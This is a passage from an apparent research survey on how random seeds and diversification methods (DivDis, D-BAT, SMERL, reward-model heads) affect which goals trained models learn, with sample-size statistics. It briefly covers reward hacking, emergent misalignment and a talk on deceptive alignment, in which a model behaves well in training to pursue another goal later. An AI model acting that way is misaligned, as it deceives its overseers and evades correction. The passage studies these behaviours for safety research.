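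The seed can affect some behaviours much more than others. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek, using three seeds. In all three runs, the model reasoned entirely in Greek, and the average length of its reasoning was between 132 and 152 words. But the share of answers without the required final line was 10%, 41% and 3%, and accuracy on logic problems was 56.2%, 35.6% and 54.0%. Every training example showed the model which language to use, which may be why the seed had no effect on the language. Similarly, the runs in the reward-hacking experiments all showed the behaviour that training rewarded but differed in other behaviours. The Greek model is more than 80 times as large as the largest one that Fehlauer and colleagues compared, so size alone does not remove the effect of the seed.

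Changing the training process does not always lead to a different solution. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tried several learning schedules on one narrow fine-tuning task, looking for runs that learned the task equally well but stayed better aligned on other questions. It found no strong examples. The original model's internal activity on a test question could also help predict how misaligned the answer would be after fine-tuning. All fine-tuning runs start from that model, so part of the outcome may be settled before the fine-tuning seed has any effect. This would fit the larger effect of pretraining seeds in the BERT experiments. However, a search over schedules doesn't show how much results vary when one schedule is repeated with many seeds, and it may have missed rare runs.

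Many comparisons between models rely on one run per model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and found no clear relationship between a model's size and how misaligned it became. Schreiber and Goldstein had earlier found a correlation of 0.67 between the two. The studies used different models, data and tests, any of which could explain the disagreement. The seed could also contribute, because the newer study used only one seed for each of its 104 combinations of model and dataset, and its error estimates do not include variation between runs.

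## How many runs it takes to describe the spread of learned goals

A single run shows one goal that a training recipe can produce. To find out what else the recipe produces, and how often, an experimenter has to repeat the training. Ramanauskas and Şimşek did this with maze agents, and their procedure would suit other systems too:

1. Fix the training recipe and decide what the seed may change.
2. Train n runs with different seeds.
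3. Check that each agent is still competent in the test.
4. Give all the agents the same cue-conflict tests and record their preference scores.
5. Plot every score and describe the whole distribution, not just its average.

The competence check matters because a failed run can look like one that learned an unusual preference. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared which kinds of text contributed most to a model's learning at each stage of training. One of the three runs with 410 million parameters went wrong, and its pattern of contributions was quite different from the others.

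### An average that fits no agent

Suppose each of ten agents chooses the line in 50% of test mazes. In another group of ten, five agents never choose it and five always do. Both groups average 50%, but only the second contains agents with different goals.

The standard deviation separates these two groups, since it is zero for the first and about 50 points for the second. But distributions with different shapes can have the same standard deviation. For example, it is about 29 points both for scores spread evenly from 0% to 100% and for scores split equally between 21% and 79%.

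*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example in which the average of 50 agents matched none of them. The paper also describes tolerance intervals, which estimate the range that contains a given share of agents, such as 90%. If the agents differ greatly, a tolerance interval stays wide as runs accumulate, while a confidence interval for the average still shrinks towards zero width.

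The simplest tolerance interval runs from the lowest score to the highest. The confidence that it covers at least a share β of all the agents the recipe could produce is

1 − nβ^(n−1) + (n − 1)βⁿ

With 46 runs, an experimenter can be 95% confident that the range of results covers at least 90% of agents. With five runs, at the same confidence level, that minimum falls to about 34%.

### Two peaks and sudden jumps

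Zhao, Qin and colleagues found real distributions like those of the two groups of ten in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026). They trained 80 models for each version of the question-forming task, in which a model can move either the first auxiliary verb or the one in the main clause. In one version, 90% of the repeated sentences were centre-embedded, which favours the main-clause rule. The three-layer models formed a single cluster at around 70% accuracy on unfamiliar questions, so they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. Some runs learned the first-auxiliary rule even when all the repeated sentences were centre-embedded.

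Two-peaked distributions can also explain why an ability sometimes seems to appear suddenly as models grow. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each network size. The smallest networks all failed. Above a certain size, some runs succeeded and others failed, and the share that succeeded rose gradually with size.

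An experimenter who trains one model of each size sees only one result from each size's distribution. If those results switch from failure to success as size increases, performance seems to jump. The most common result also jumps once successes outnumber failures, although the probability of success may have risen only from 45% to 55%. Zhao and colleagues saw a sudden jump with some seeds and a smooth improvement with others. Successful runs did appear abruptly, at three layers when the researchers varied depth and at two attention heads per layer when they varied width.

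In a counting task, average accuracy fell over part of the range as networks became wider because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving. Someone who saw only the average might conclude that width harms the ability.

All-or-nothing scoring can create artificial peaks, since an answer with one wrong digit counts the same as nonsense. Zhao and colleagues therefore also measured the loss on the worst-predicted token, which changes smoothly, and still found clusters. They also found clusters in a larger language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, after resetting its last attention layer and output layer with 80 seeds and training it on news mixed with multiple-choice questions. When 10% of the data was questions, some runs scored near 0% because they had not learned the answer format, while others scored at or above the chance level of 25%. The split was not visible in the training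 loss, whose distribution across runs had a single smooth peak. These runs shared most of their starting weights, so they do not show how much complete pretraining runs would differ.

Hartigan's dip test checks for more than one peak by measuring how far the data lie from the closest single-peaked distribution. It gave p < 0.001 for the 80 Qwen runs, but it needs a fair number of runs. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter agent to correct its mistakes on copies of real websites, including failing to click a filter for remote jobs. When they repeated the training with five different seeds, the agent clicked the filter on 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of the relevant screens. In an earlier draft, they had concluded from failed attempts that training could not fix this mistake.

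The dip test gave p = 0.38 for five runs and p = 0.07 for ten. The second result is still above the usual threshold of 0.05, although a separate comparison favoured two clusters, near 9% and 80%.

### Variation within one agent

A score near 50% can also come from a mixture of goals within one agent. Dorn and colleagues see this as an accidental form of goal conditioning, in which the input determines which of several goals the agent pursues. For example, an agent might go to the line if there is a wall on its left and to the gem otherwise. Its preference score would then depend on how many test mazes have a wall there, so a new set of mazes could change the score even if the agent stayed the same.

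An experimenter can separate variation within agents from variation between them by recording every choice and running each maze more than once. The table compares four imaginary groups of ten agents. Each group chooses the line 50% of the time on average.

| Behaviour | Agents' scores | Same agent repeats its choice in the same maze | Two agents agree in the same maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five always choose the line, five the gem | 0% or 100% | Always | 44% of the time |
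| All go to the nearer object | About 50% | Always | Always |
| Each responds to a different, unrelated feature of the maze | About 50% | Always | About 50% of the time |
| All choose at random | About 50% | About 50% of the time | About 50% of the time |

If each agent responds to a different feature, the seed has a large effect on behaviour but the preference scores have no spread. Measuring seed sensitivity from those scores alone would miss this effect.

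### What a given number of runs can rule out

If a recipe produces an outcome with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an outcome has a 1 in 500 chance of occurring in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in 512 runs, the number of white-line maze agents, is about 64%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 1,497 runs.

The same formula gives the highest plausible rate for an outcome that no run has produced. The table lists these rates at 95% confidence.

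| Runs without the outcome | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,497 | 0.2% |

Studies with two seeds, such as those of emergent misalignment, can rule out very little about what a third seed would do. Agreement among five runs is also weak evidence that a recipe always produces the same goal. If 80% of a recipe's runs follow colour and 20% follow shape, five runs will all follow the same feature about a third of the time.

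If an outcome appears once in 512 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. *Below the Noise Floor* (2026) describes training small language models to imitate larger ones, with three to six seeds per method. With one method, a run in the final batch collapsed to a score of 0.9%. The paper concludes that such collapses happen but does not claim a rate for them.

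Estimating the frequency of a common outcome precisely also takes many runs. Measuring a share near 50% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 385. The spread of scores between seeds is also hard to estimate. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, three seeds had average scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Their standard deviation is 4.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points. That interval assumes a bell-shaped distribution, which would be wrong if the low score came from an occasional failure.

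For comparing the average results of two recipes, a common approximation of the runs needed per recipe is

16 × σ² / Δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference to detect. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. Sahu and Pandey estimate that distinguishing two of their tasks, with a difference of 18 points and a standard deviation of about 30, would take about 46 runs each. If the runs split evenly between scores of 0% and 100%, detecting a 10-point change in the average takes about 400 runs per recipe.

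### Looking for outliers in many tests

Ramanauskas and Şimşek searched 11,264 numbers for outliers among the white-line agents. If one number in a thousand looked strange by chance, they would find about 11 such numbers. They also searched combinations of scores, which made chance outliers more likely.

Retesting a suspicious agent on new mazes is an easy way to check that its behaviour is real. It does not correct the estimate of how common the behaviour is, because the researchers chose which behaviour to count after seeing the data. With enough tests, almost every agent will be unique in some respect. Agent-439's preference for a white gem over a yellow line is one such oddity, and no one had singled it out beforehand, so the interval of 0.005% to 1.1% is not a fair estimate of its rate. To get a fair estimate, researchers would have to define the behaviour first and then train new agents.

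### Separating initial weights from data order

A crossed design uses separate seeds for different sources of randomness and trains a model for every combination of seeds. The study of 270 bracket models used this design on a small scale. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* combined 25 seeds for the initial weights of BERT's final layer with 25 seeds for data order, giving 625 runs on each of three tasks.

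On a paraphrase task, the standard deviation of the validation score was 0.061 across all runs. Among runs with either the initial weights or the data order held fixed, it averaged 0.058 or 0.059, depending on which was fixed. Fixing either one therefore removed only about 6% to 10% of the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. Most of the variance came from particular combinations of weights and data order, or from something the seeds did not control. Repeating each combination would separate these two possibilities.

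An experimenter who varied only the weights would have seen almost the full spread and might have attributed all of it to the weights. Varying only the data order could have led them to attribute it all to the data order instead. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found the same pattern in a language model with 300 million parameters. The standard deviation of its loss was 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied and 0.0072 when only the data order varied, though each figure comes from just five runs.

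A likely reason is that training amplifies any small difference. In *Calibrated Chaos*, Jordan (2023) multiplied one randomly chosen weight of an image classifier by 1.001 before training. After 128 passes through the data, the altered network classified 5.14% of test images differently from the original, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds.

Some seeds may still be better than others. On the paraphrase task, the difference between the best and worst initial weights had a p-value of 0.000002, and the difference between the best and worst data orders had a p-value of 0.008. The second result is weak evidence, because comparing the best and worst of 25 groups typically gives a p-value about that small even if the seeds have no effect.

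The choice of what to vary can also hide differences between runs. Sahu and Pandey trained agents on every combination of three training sets and eight training seeds. For the remote-jobs filter, the choice of data accounted for 48% of the variance and the training seed for about 10%. None of 24 runs scored below 10% when the training sets came from a single batch of recordings, but three of ten did when the batches were freshly collected.

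### When the spread is only test noise

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained an image classifier with 10,000 seeds and found accuracies from 89.01% to 90.83%. Computer vision researchers often treat a gap of this size as a real improvement. Picard concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better, but Jordan argues that most variation of this kind is harmless.

Jordan trained a similar classifier 60,000 times and divided the 10,000 test images into two halves. After full training, the run that scored highest on the first half was no better than average on the second. The best quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 percentage points. The seeds behind the high scores had worked well for those particular images and were hardly better in general.

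In the published version, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (2024), Jordan estimates how much real variation remains. Suppose a share εᵢ of runs misclassify image i, and errors on different images are independent. The variance of the test error would then be

(1/n²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

where n is the number of test images. Subtracting this from the observed variance, with a tiny correction for the size of the test set, leaves the variance that would remain with unlimited test images. The standard deviation falls from 0.149 percentage points to 0.033.

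Jordan also argues that some variation in test error between runs is inevitable. Among images that 30% of runs label "cat", about 30% really are cats, a property known as calibration. Runs must therefore disagree about uncertain images. With two classes and equally good runs, calibration implies that the variance of the test error is about the average error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test images. With an average error rate of 5% on 10,000 images, equally good runs would still vary with a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points.

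The argument applies to average accuracy on images like those in training, after training has converged. After only four passes through the data, the observed standard deviation was 0.56 points, and 0.52 after removing test noise. The larger BERT model in Jordan's fine-tuning experiment also varied far more than test noise could explain.

Unfamiliar images are another exception. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated a real standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary test images and 0.257 points on sketches, so the variance was 58 times as large on sketches.

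Cue-conflict tests are out-of-distribution by design, so Jordan's result is no reason to dismiss differences between runs on them. The same calculation can check whether test noise explains those differences. If half the agents choose the line in all 1,000 test mazes and half never do, each maze has a 50% split. If the agents had instead chosen independently in each maze at that rate, they would all score near 50%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points rather than 50.

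## Training models to disagree in order to find alternative goals

Repeating a training run with new seeds is a slow way to find other goals that fit the training data. If one run in 100 learns shape and the rest learn colour, an experimenter needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing shape at least once. Image classifiers often rely on the same cue whatever the seed, so the share of runs that learn a different cue may be much lower than one in 100.

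Light fine-tuning can make alternative goals harder to find, because every run starts from the same pretrained weights. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compared fine-tuned copies of models such as CLIP and GPT-2. Copies that differed only in the order or choice of their training examples were less accurate on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, but agreed with each other almost as often. They must therefore have shared many of their mistakes. Only starting each copy's final layer from different random weights reliably made their mistakes differ enough for agreement to predict accuracy.

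Another approach, called diversification, changes the training loss to favour a group of models that fit the training data in different ways. It aims to produce distinct candidates for someone to choose from later, rather than averaging the models' answers as an ordinary ensemble does.

### Penalising similar gradients

*Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) compares models by their input gradients. An input gradient lists, for each part of the input, how much the model's output would change if that part changed slightly. If the input is one number for colour and one for shape, a model that outputs the colour number has the gradient (1, 0), and one that outputs the shape number has (0, 1). Multiplying two gradients entry by entry and adding the results gives their alignment, which is 1 for two colour models and 0 for a colour model and a shape model.

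The method trains n models at once, from different initial weights, to minimise

Σᵢ Lᵢ + λ × Σᵢ≠ⱼ Σₖ ∇gᵢ(xₖ) · ∇gⱼ(xₖ)

Here Lᵢ is the ordinary classification loss of model i, ∇gᵢ(xₖ) is the input gradient of its highest score on training example k, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The classification loss makes the models give the same answers on the training examples. If their gradients differ, their answers diverge as inputs move away from those examples. The training itself needs no extra data.

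Teney and colleagues tested the method on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing, and a vehicle or animal from the CIFAR-10 collection. In training, any one of the pictures was enough to predict the label, but in each test only one of them still predicted it. The table shows the accuracy of the best model in each set; guessing gives 50%.

| Models | Digit | House number | Clothing | CIFAR-10 picture |
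|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 with different seeds | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 32 with the gradient penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| Trained with only that picture informative | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

The researchers repeated the experiment five times, and every ordinary model relied on the digit alone. In every set trained with the penalty, each of the four pictures had at least one model that used it, and a model typically did well on only one of the tests. Pezeshki and colleagues had used a different penalty, on large outputs, against gradient starvation. It did not help in this experiment, and accuracy on the other three pictures stayed at about 50%.

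### Independent answers on unlabelled images

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, compare models' answers instead of their gradients. Their method, DivDis, trains one network with several output layers, called heads, and uses a second set of images that have no labels. It works as follows:

1. Train every head to label the training images correctly.
2. At the same time, push the heads' answers on the unlabelled images towards statistical independence.
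3. Find the unlabelled images on which the heads differ most, and ask a person to label a few of them.
4. Keep the head that gets the most of these right.

The loss for the first two steps is

Σᵢ Lᵢ + λ₁ × Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(ŷᵢ; ŷⱼ) + λ₂ × Σᵢ KL(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y))

The middle term is the mutual information between two heads' answers, ŷᵢ and ŷⱼ:

I(ŷᵢ; ŷⱼ) = Σ p(a, b) × log(p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)))

Here p(a, b) is the share of unlabelled images on which head i answers a and head j answers b, while p(a) and p(b) are the shares for each head separately. The result is zero when one head's answer gives no information about the other's. The last term in the loss keeps each head's mix of answers close to an expected mix, p(y), such as the one in the training data.

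Suppose the training images show only red squares, labelled 1, and blue circles, labelled 0. The unlabelled set has four images:

| Rule | Red square | Red circle | Blue square | Blue circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shape | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reversed colour | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If both heads use colour, they both answer 1 on half the images and both answer 0 on the other half. Independent heads would produce each of these combinations only a quarter of the time. The mutual information is therefore

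½ × log(½ / ¼) + ½ × log(½ / ¼) = log 2 ≈ 0.69

If one head uses colour and the other uses shape, each of the four possible pairs of answers occurs once. Every fraction inside the logarithm is then ¼ / ¼, so the mutual information is zero. Both heads still label every training image correctly, so the total loss is lower than if they used the same feature.

Lee and colleagues chose independence over maximum disagreement because a head that reverses another's answers, as in the reversed-colour rule, disagrees with it every time but still relies on the same feature. The mutual information between the two heads is again 0.69. The last term in the loss discourages a head from always answering 1, which would make it independent of every other head. If the expected mix of answers is half and half, this term gives such a head a penalty of log 2.

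Once the heads have split, a single label for the red circle is enough to choose between them.

Lee and colleagues made their main comparison with ordinary models on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. In training, waterbirds always appeared against water and landbirds against land, so a network could classify the photographs by the bird or the background. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. A pair of independently trained models scored 34.8%, and using labels to choose the better one raised this only to 36.0%, because neither had learned a good rule for the bird. DivDis, with two heads and 16 labels, scored 82.4%. Their own implementation of the gradient penalty scored 33.4%, so that method's success on the collages did not carry over to these photographs.

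### Training models in turn

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, also use unlabelled images, but they train separate models one after another. Their method is called D-BAT:

1. Train the first model in the ordinary way.
2. Train a second model on the same labelled data, with a penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabelled images.
3. Add further models if needed, penalising agreement with all the earlier ones.
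4. Use some labelled examples to choose a model, or average their answers.

With two possible labels, the second model's loss is its classification loss plus α times the average of this penalty over the unlabelled images:

−log(p₁(0) × p₂(1) + p₁(1) × p₂(0))

Here p₁(0) is the probability that the first model assigns to label 0, and the other terms follow the same pattern. The sum inside the logarithm is the probability that the models give different answers if each samples its answer from its own probabilities. If both assign a probability of 0.9 to the same label, the sum is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If they assign 0.9 to opposite labels, the sum is 0.82 and the penalty is 0.20.

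Pagliardini and colleagues prove that training models to disagree works in a simple case where colour and shape predict the label equally well. If the first model uses only colour, and the unlabelled data include the combinations of colour and shape missing from the training data, the best second model uses only shape.

One test of D-BAT used coloured digits. In training, either colour or shape was enough to identify a digit, but in the test the colours were random. An ordinary model scored 12.3%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, while the better of two D-BAT models scored 90.2%. With only the digits 0 to 4 for training and testing, and the digits 5 to 9 as unlabelled data, D-BAT still scored 90.1%.

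The choice of unlabelled images matters more in some tasks. When each image joined a digit to a photograph of a car or a truck, D-BAT scored 73.3% with unlabelled images from the test distribution, but 58.0% with photographs of other things, such as frogs and cats. Guessing would score 50%. Gains on more realistic data also vary. On tissue images from an unfamiliar hospital, D-BAT raised accuracy from 80.3% to 93.1%, but on photographs of everyday objects it raised accuracy only from 50.4% to 51.1%.

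### The mix of unlabelled images

DivDis and D-BAT work best with different unlabelled data. The table compares their diversity losses on all four images above and on just the red circle and the blue square, where colour and shape conflict. The losses are for DivDis heads that give their answers a probability of 1 and D-BAT models that give theirs a probability of 0.9.

| Rules | DivDis, four images | DivDis, two images | D-BAT, four images | D-BAT, two images |
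|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and colour | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| Colour and shape | 0 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| Colour and reversed colour | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

On the two conflicting images, shape always gives the opposite answer to colour. Mutual information is as high in this case as when the answers always agree, so DivDis's penalty does not push the heads to split. D-BAT works well on these two images, but with all four images its penalty is lowest for a rule that reverses colour. That rule mislabels the red squares and blue circles from training, and only the classification loss penalises it.

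Benoit, Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023), using images that joined digits to photographs of cars and trucks. D-BAT did best when the digit and the vehicle conflicted in all the unlabelled images, and DivDis did best when they conflicted in half of them. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the proportion of conflicting images didn't suit the method.

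If the digit and the vehicle always indicate the same label in the unlabelled images, neither method can separate them. An experimenter therefore needs images in which the relevant features indicate different labels, although nobody has to label all the images or name the features in advance.

### Rules that nobody cares about

Many rules that fit the training data are uninteresting. Even in the four-image example, the training labels cover only two images, and the other two can be labelled in four ways. Two of these labellings match the colour and shape rules, and the others match "red or square" and "red and square". With 20 unlabelled images, there would be more than a million possible labellings.

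Benoit and colleagues prove that disagreement alone may never lead to the intended goal. For n unlabelled examples with two possible labels, there is always a set of 2n − 1 rules that fit the training data and agree with each other on at most half of the unlabelled examples, but none is right more than half the time.

Benoit and colleagues found that the extra models from DivDis and D-BAT still followed rules that the network learns easily, so the search does not cover all labellings evenly. This makes an intelligible alternative more likely, but which alternatives are found depends on the network. In one experiment with D-BAT, a simple fully connected network scored 89.2% and a ResNet-18 56.7%. With the same training data but different unlabelled images, the fully connected network scored 55.4% and the ResNet-18 77.0%.

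D-BAT can also fail if the unlabelled images are easy to distinguish from the training images. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that a second model may then learn to tell the two sets apart and change its answers only on the unlabelled set, without learning another useful feature.

Adding more heads or models does not reliably solve these problems. On a simple task with points on a plane, Lee and colleagues trained 20 heads that together covered the range of straight boundaries compatible with the data. But on the bird photographs, DivDis's accuracy stayed between 48% and 52% when Benoit and colleagues increased the number of heads from two to five, and D-BAT's accuracy stayed at 57.1%. More models did help the gradient penalty, whose best accuracy on the CIFAR-10 picture rose from 55.8% with eight models to 61.7% with 96. Teney and colleagues caution that a small set of models may mix useful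 and misleading features in one model, while a large set may split a useful rule between several.

### Different behaviour for nearly the same reward

In reinforcement learning, a reward for being different could lead an agent to neglect its task. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, avoid this by rewarding diversity only when the agent performs nearly as well as possible. Their method, SMERL, trains one network to follow several policies:

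1. Train an ordinary agent and record its best total reward, R*.
2. At the start of each episode, choose a random number z from a small set and give it to the new agent as part of its input.
3. Train a second network, the discriminator, to guess z from the states the agent visits.
4. If the episode's total reward R is within ε of R*, add a bonus for states that make z easy to guess.

The reward at each step is

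r + α × 1[R ≥ R* − ε] × (log q(z | s) − log p(z))

where r is the task reward, q(z | s) is the probability the discriminator assigns to the correct z in state s, and p(z) is the probability of choosing that z. The term 1[…] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With five equally likely values of z, the expression in the last brackets is 0 if the discriminator is guessing and log 5, or about 1.61, if it is certain.

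In a new environment, the agent tries each policy for one episode and keeps the best. Kumar and colleagues trained five policies for a simulated running robot, then pushed one of the robot's joints with varying force. Total rewards were negative, so scores closer to zero are better. Without the push, the policies scored between −133.1 and −72.3. At a force of 500, the policy that had been worst did best, scoring −283.7, while the one that had been best scored −669.5.

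These policies are different ways of reaching the same goal. SMERL would not necessarily find different goals, because its bonus depends on behaviour in the training environment. An agent that seeks yellow objects and one that seeks lines can take identical paths through the yellow-line mazes. The discriminator could not tell these agents apart, so SMERL would give no bonus for learning both goals.

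Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) looked for different goals in *CoinRun* using 50 levels where the coin had moved, so that getting it was no longer the same as reaching the right-hand end. Their algorithm, ACE, used images from these levels, without any reward information, to produce two candidate reward functions, one for each goal. A person could choose between them by comparing two images. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on the chosen reward.

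This agent collected the coin in 71.7% of new levels, compared with 59.1% for an ordinary agent and 55.5% for a program that just kept moving right. An agent trained on the average of the two candidate rewards, with no human choosing between them, collected it in 65.4%. The comparison with the ordinary agent favours ACE somewhat, since the ordinary agent had no further training in levels with a moved coin. ACE is also proprietary, and the paper does not give its loss function, so it is hard to tell how readily it would find the right candidates in another task.

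### Reward models and language models

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people prefer. Preference data can fit several rules, such as favouring the most helpful answer or the most harmless one. In *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) put 100 prediction heads on one reward model and used a few labelled comparisons to set each head's weight.

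Their method, HyRe, adds the output of a fixed random network to each head, which helps keep the heads different during training without a loss that rewards disagreement. It then gives each head a weight proportional to e^(−m), where m is the number of labelled comparisons the head gets wrong, so each extra mistake divides the head's weight by about 2.7.

With equal weights, the heads correctly predicted 66.3% of preferences about helpfulness and 50.9% of those about harmlessness. Reweighting them with examples about harmlessness raised accuracy on harmlessness to 57.7% and lowered accuracy on helpfulness to 64.2%. This modest shift shows that the heads had learned somewhat different rules. On RewardBench, a broader test, a reward model with 2 billion parameters originally scored 88.4%. It scored 87.1% with 100 equally weighted heads and 89.7% after the heads were reweighted with ten examples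 for each type of data. Reweighting did not help on four other datasets, where the correct rule may have been outside the range the heads covered.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that losses that explicitly reward disagreement overcame the preference for simple features on images that joined digits to photographs, and beat ordinary ensembles in larger image classifiers. These losses did not appear to help language models. Focusing on difficult examples either led to the same solutions as ordinary ensembles or introduced misleading correlations. The paper suggests that the method still needs a way to pick out structured subsets of the data.

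Some work on reward models relies on disagreement that arises without a loss that encourages it. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) detects answers unlike those in training by using the standard deviation of scores from several reward models, which differ in their seeds or in their share of the data. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) points out that this method can miss errors that all the models make. Such errors may remain even when the models come from different families. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model trained on the average judgement of four different evaluators first improved at mathematics problems, but with further training its accuracy fell while the evaluators' average score kept rising.

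*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) applies a condition like SMERL's to language models, rewarding diversity only in responses that pass a quality threshold. It measures diversity by how far a response's meaning is from that of the closest alternative. This encourages one model to give varied answers, which is different from finding several goals that a model could have learned.

### Possible goals without probabilities

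None of these methods estimates how often ordinary training would find each rule. In the example with squares and circles, DivDis would ideally produce one colour head and one shape head whether ordinary training learned shape in half of its runs or in none.

In the collage experiment, none of the 160 ordinary models across the five repeats used the CIFAR-10 picture, so at 95% confidence, fewer than 2% of ordinary runs would. But every set trained with the gradient penalty contained a model that did. More of the models in these sets used the digit or the clothing than the other pictures, so the easier features still had an advantage. These shares also depend on the penalty and the size of the set, so they can't be used to estimate how often ordinary training would produce models that use each picture.

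The share of models in a set that behave a certain way can be meaningful if the set was trained to match a known share. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a collection of reward functions so that the share scoring one answer above another matches the share of human annotators who prefer that answer. Those shares describe people's preferences. Getting a comparable target for how often a training recipe produces each goal would require repeating the ordinary training.

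Diversification can still make those repeated runs more informative by finding inputs on which the possible rules give different answers. If DivDis picked out the red circle, an experimenter could show it to 100 ordinary models and count how many classify it by colour and how many by shape.

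## Chance or bias: whether retraining would give the same goal

Retraining with a new seed changed what the model learned in some of these experiments but not in others. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), researchers fine-tuned pretrained vision networks to judge whether objects in an image were the same or different. Every run started from the same weights, so the seed affected only how the training images were batched. Results still varied in the two setups that did best on unfamiliar images. One of the five runs did much worse than the rest in one setup, and two of the five did in the other. The gap appeared on all three test sets, so test noise is unlikely to explain it.

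The table compares this case with the maze agents of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, the symbol classifiers of Scimeca and colleagues, the bracket models of *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, and the BERT copies of McCoy and colleagues.

| Choice | How equal the features were | What the seed changed | Runs | Did the runs split? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red or green channel in black mazes | Equally predictive, one channel each | Initial weights and training mazes | 100 | Yes, about evenly, though many used both |
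| Colour, size, shape or orientation of symbols | Equally predictive, but colour was much simpler | Initial weights | 10 per architecture | No, all relied mainly on colour |
| Counting or nesting brackets | Equally predictive, but ease depended on the network | Initial weights and data order | 270 across 18 settings | In some settings |
| Word overlap or grammar in BERT | Grammar was slightly more predictive | Data order and the final classifier's weights | 100 | Yes, from 0% to 66% on swapped sentences |
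| Same or different objects | Not measured | Batches of training images | 5 per setup | Yes, clearly in two setups |

The first two rows fit the earlier conclusion that the seed matters when the features are about equally easy to learn. The other rows are weaker evidence. For BERT, for example, nobody measured how easy each feature was to learn, apart from observing which one the copies used.

### Locked-in accidents or a fixed bias

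There are two accounts of how training selects one solution from many. In the first, training is path dependent, meaning that the final model's behaviour is sensitive to details of the training process. If one feature gains an early lead by chance, the model comes to rely on it for the task and further training doesn't undo this, as in symmetry breaking. In the second, similar runs reach the same kind of solution regardless of these details, and the inductive bias of the training setup determines which kind.

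Evan Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* is about models that behave well in training only so that they can pursue another goal later. Hubinger estimates how likely such a model is in two possible worlds, one with high path dependence and one with low. Under high path dependence, Hubinger looks at how many steps lead from an untrained network to such a model and how much each step improves performance. Under low path dependence, the route doesn't matter, and Hubinger compares how simple the finished models are.

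The two accounts have different practical consequences. If accidents get locked in, two developers who follow nearly the same recipe could get models with different goals, and small differences in their code could affect which goal a model ends up with. But developers would learn a lot about the finished model by testing it halfway through training, and an early correction could last. If bias decides the outcome, developers with similar recipes should get similar goals, and they would have to change the recipe to get a different one. Early tests and corrections would be less useful, because later training could replace whatever the network had learned.

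As evidence for path dependence, Hubinger cites the BERT copies and reinforcement learning, where the same setup sometimes learns a task and sometimes fails. But an agent that fails to learn does not have a different goal, so the reinforcement learning example is weak evidence about which goal an agent learns when several fit equally well. As evidence against path dependence, Hubinger cites "grokking", in which a network trained on arithmetic does badly on new problems for a long time and then learns the exact rule. But new arithmetic problems have only one right answer, so grokking does not show what happens when two general rules both fit. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but considered both accounts plausible.

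### How often random weights give the same function

Scimeca and colleagues explained the preference for colour by the number of weight settings that classify by colour. That explanation works only if training tends to find the solutions that are common among random weights. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether it does. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard method of adjusting a network's weights after each small batch of examples. Their main finding is

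P_SGD(f | S) ≈ P_B(f | S)

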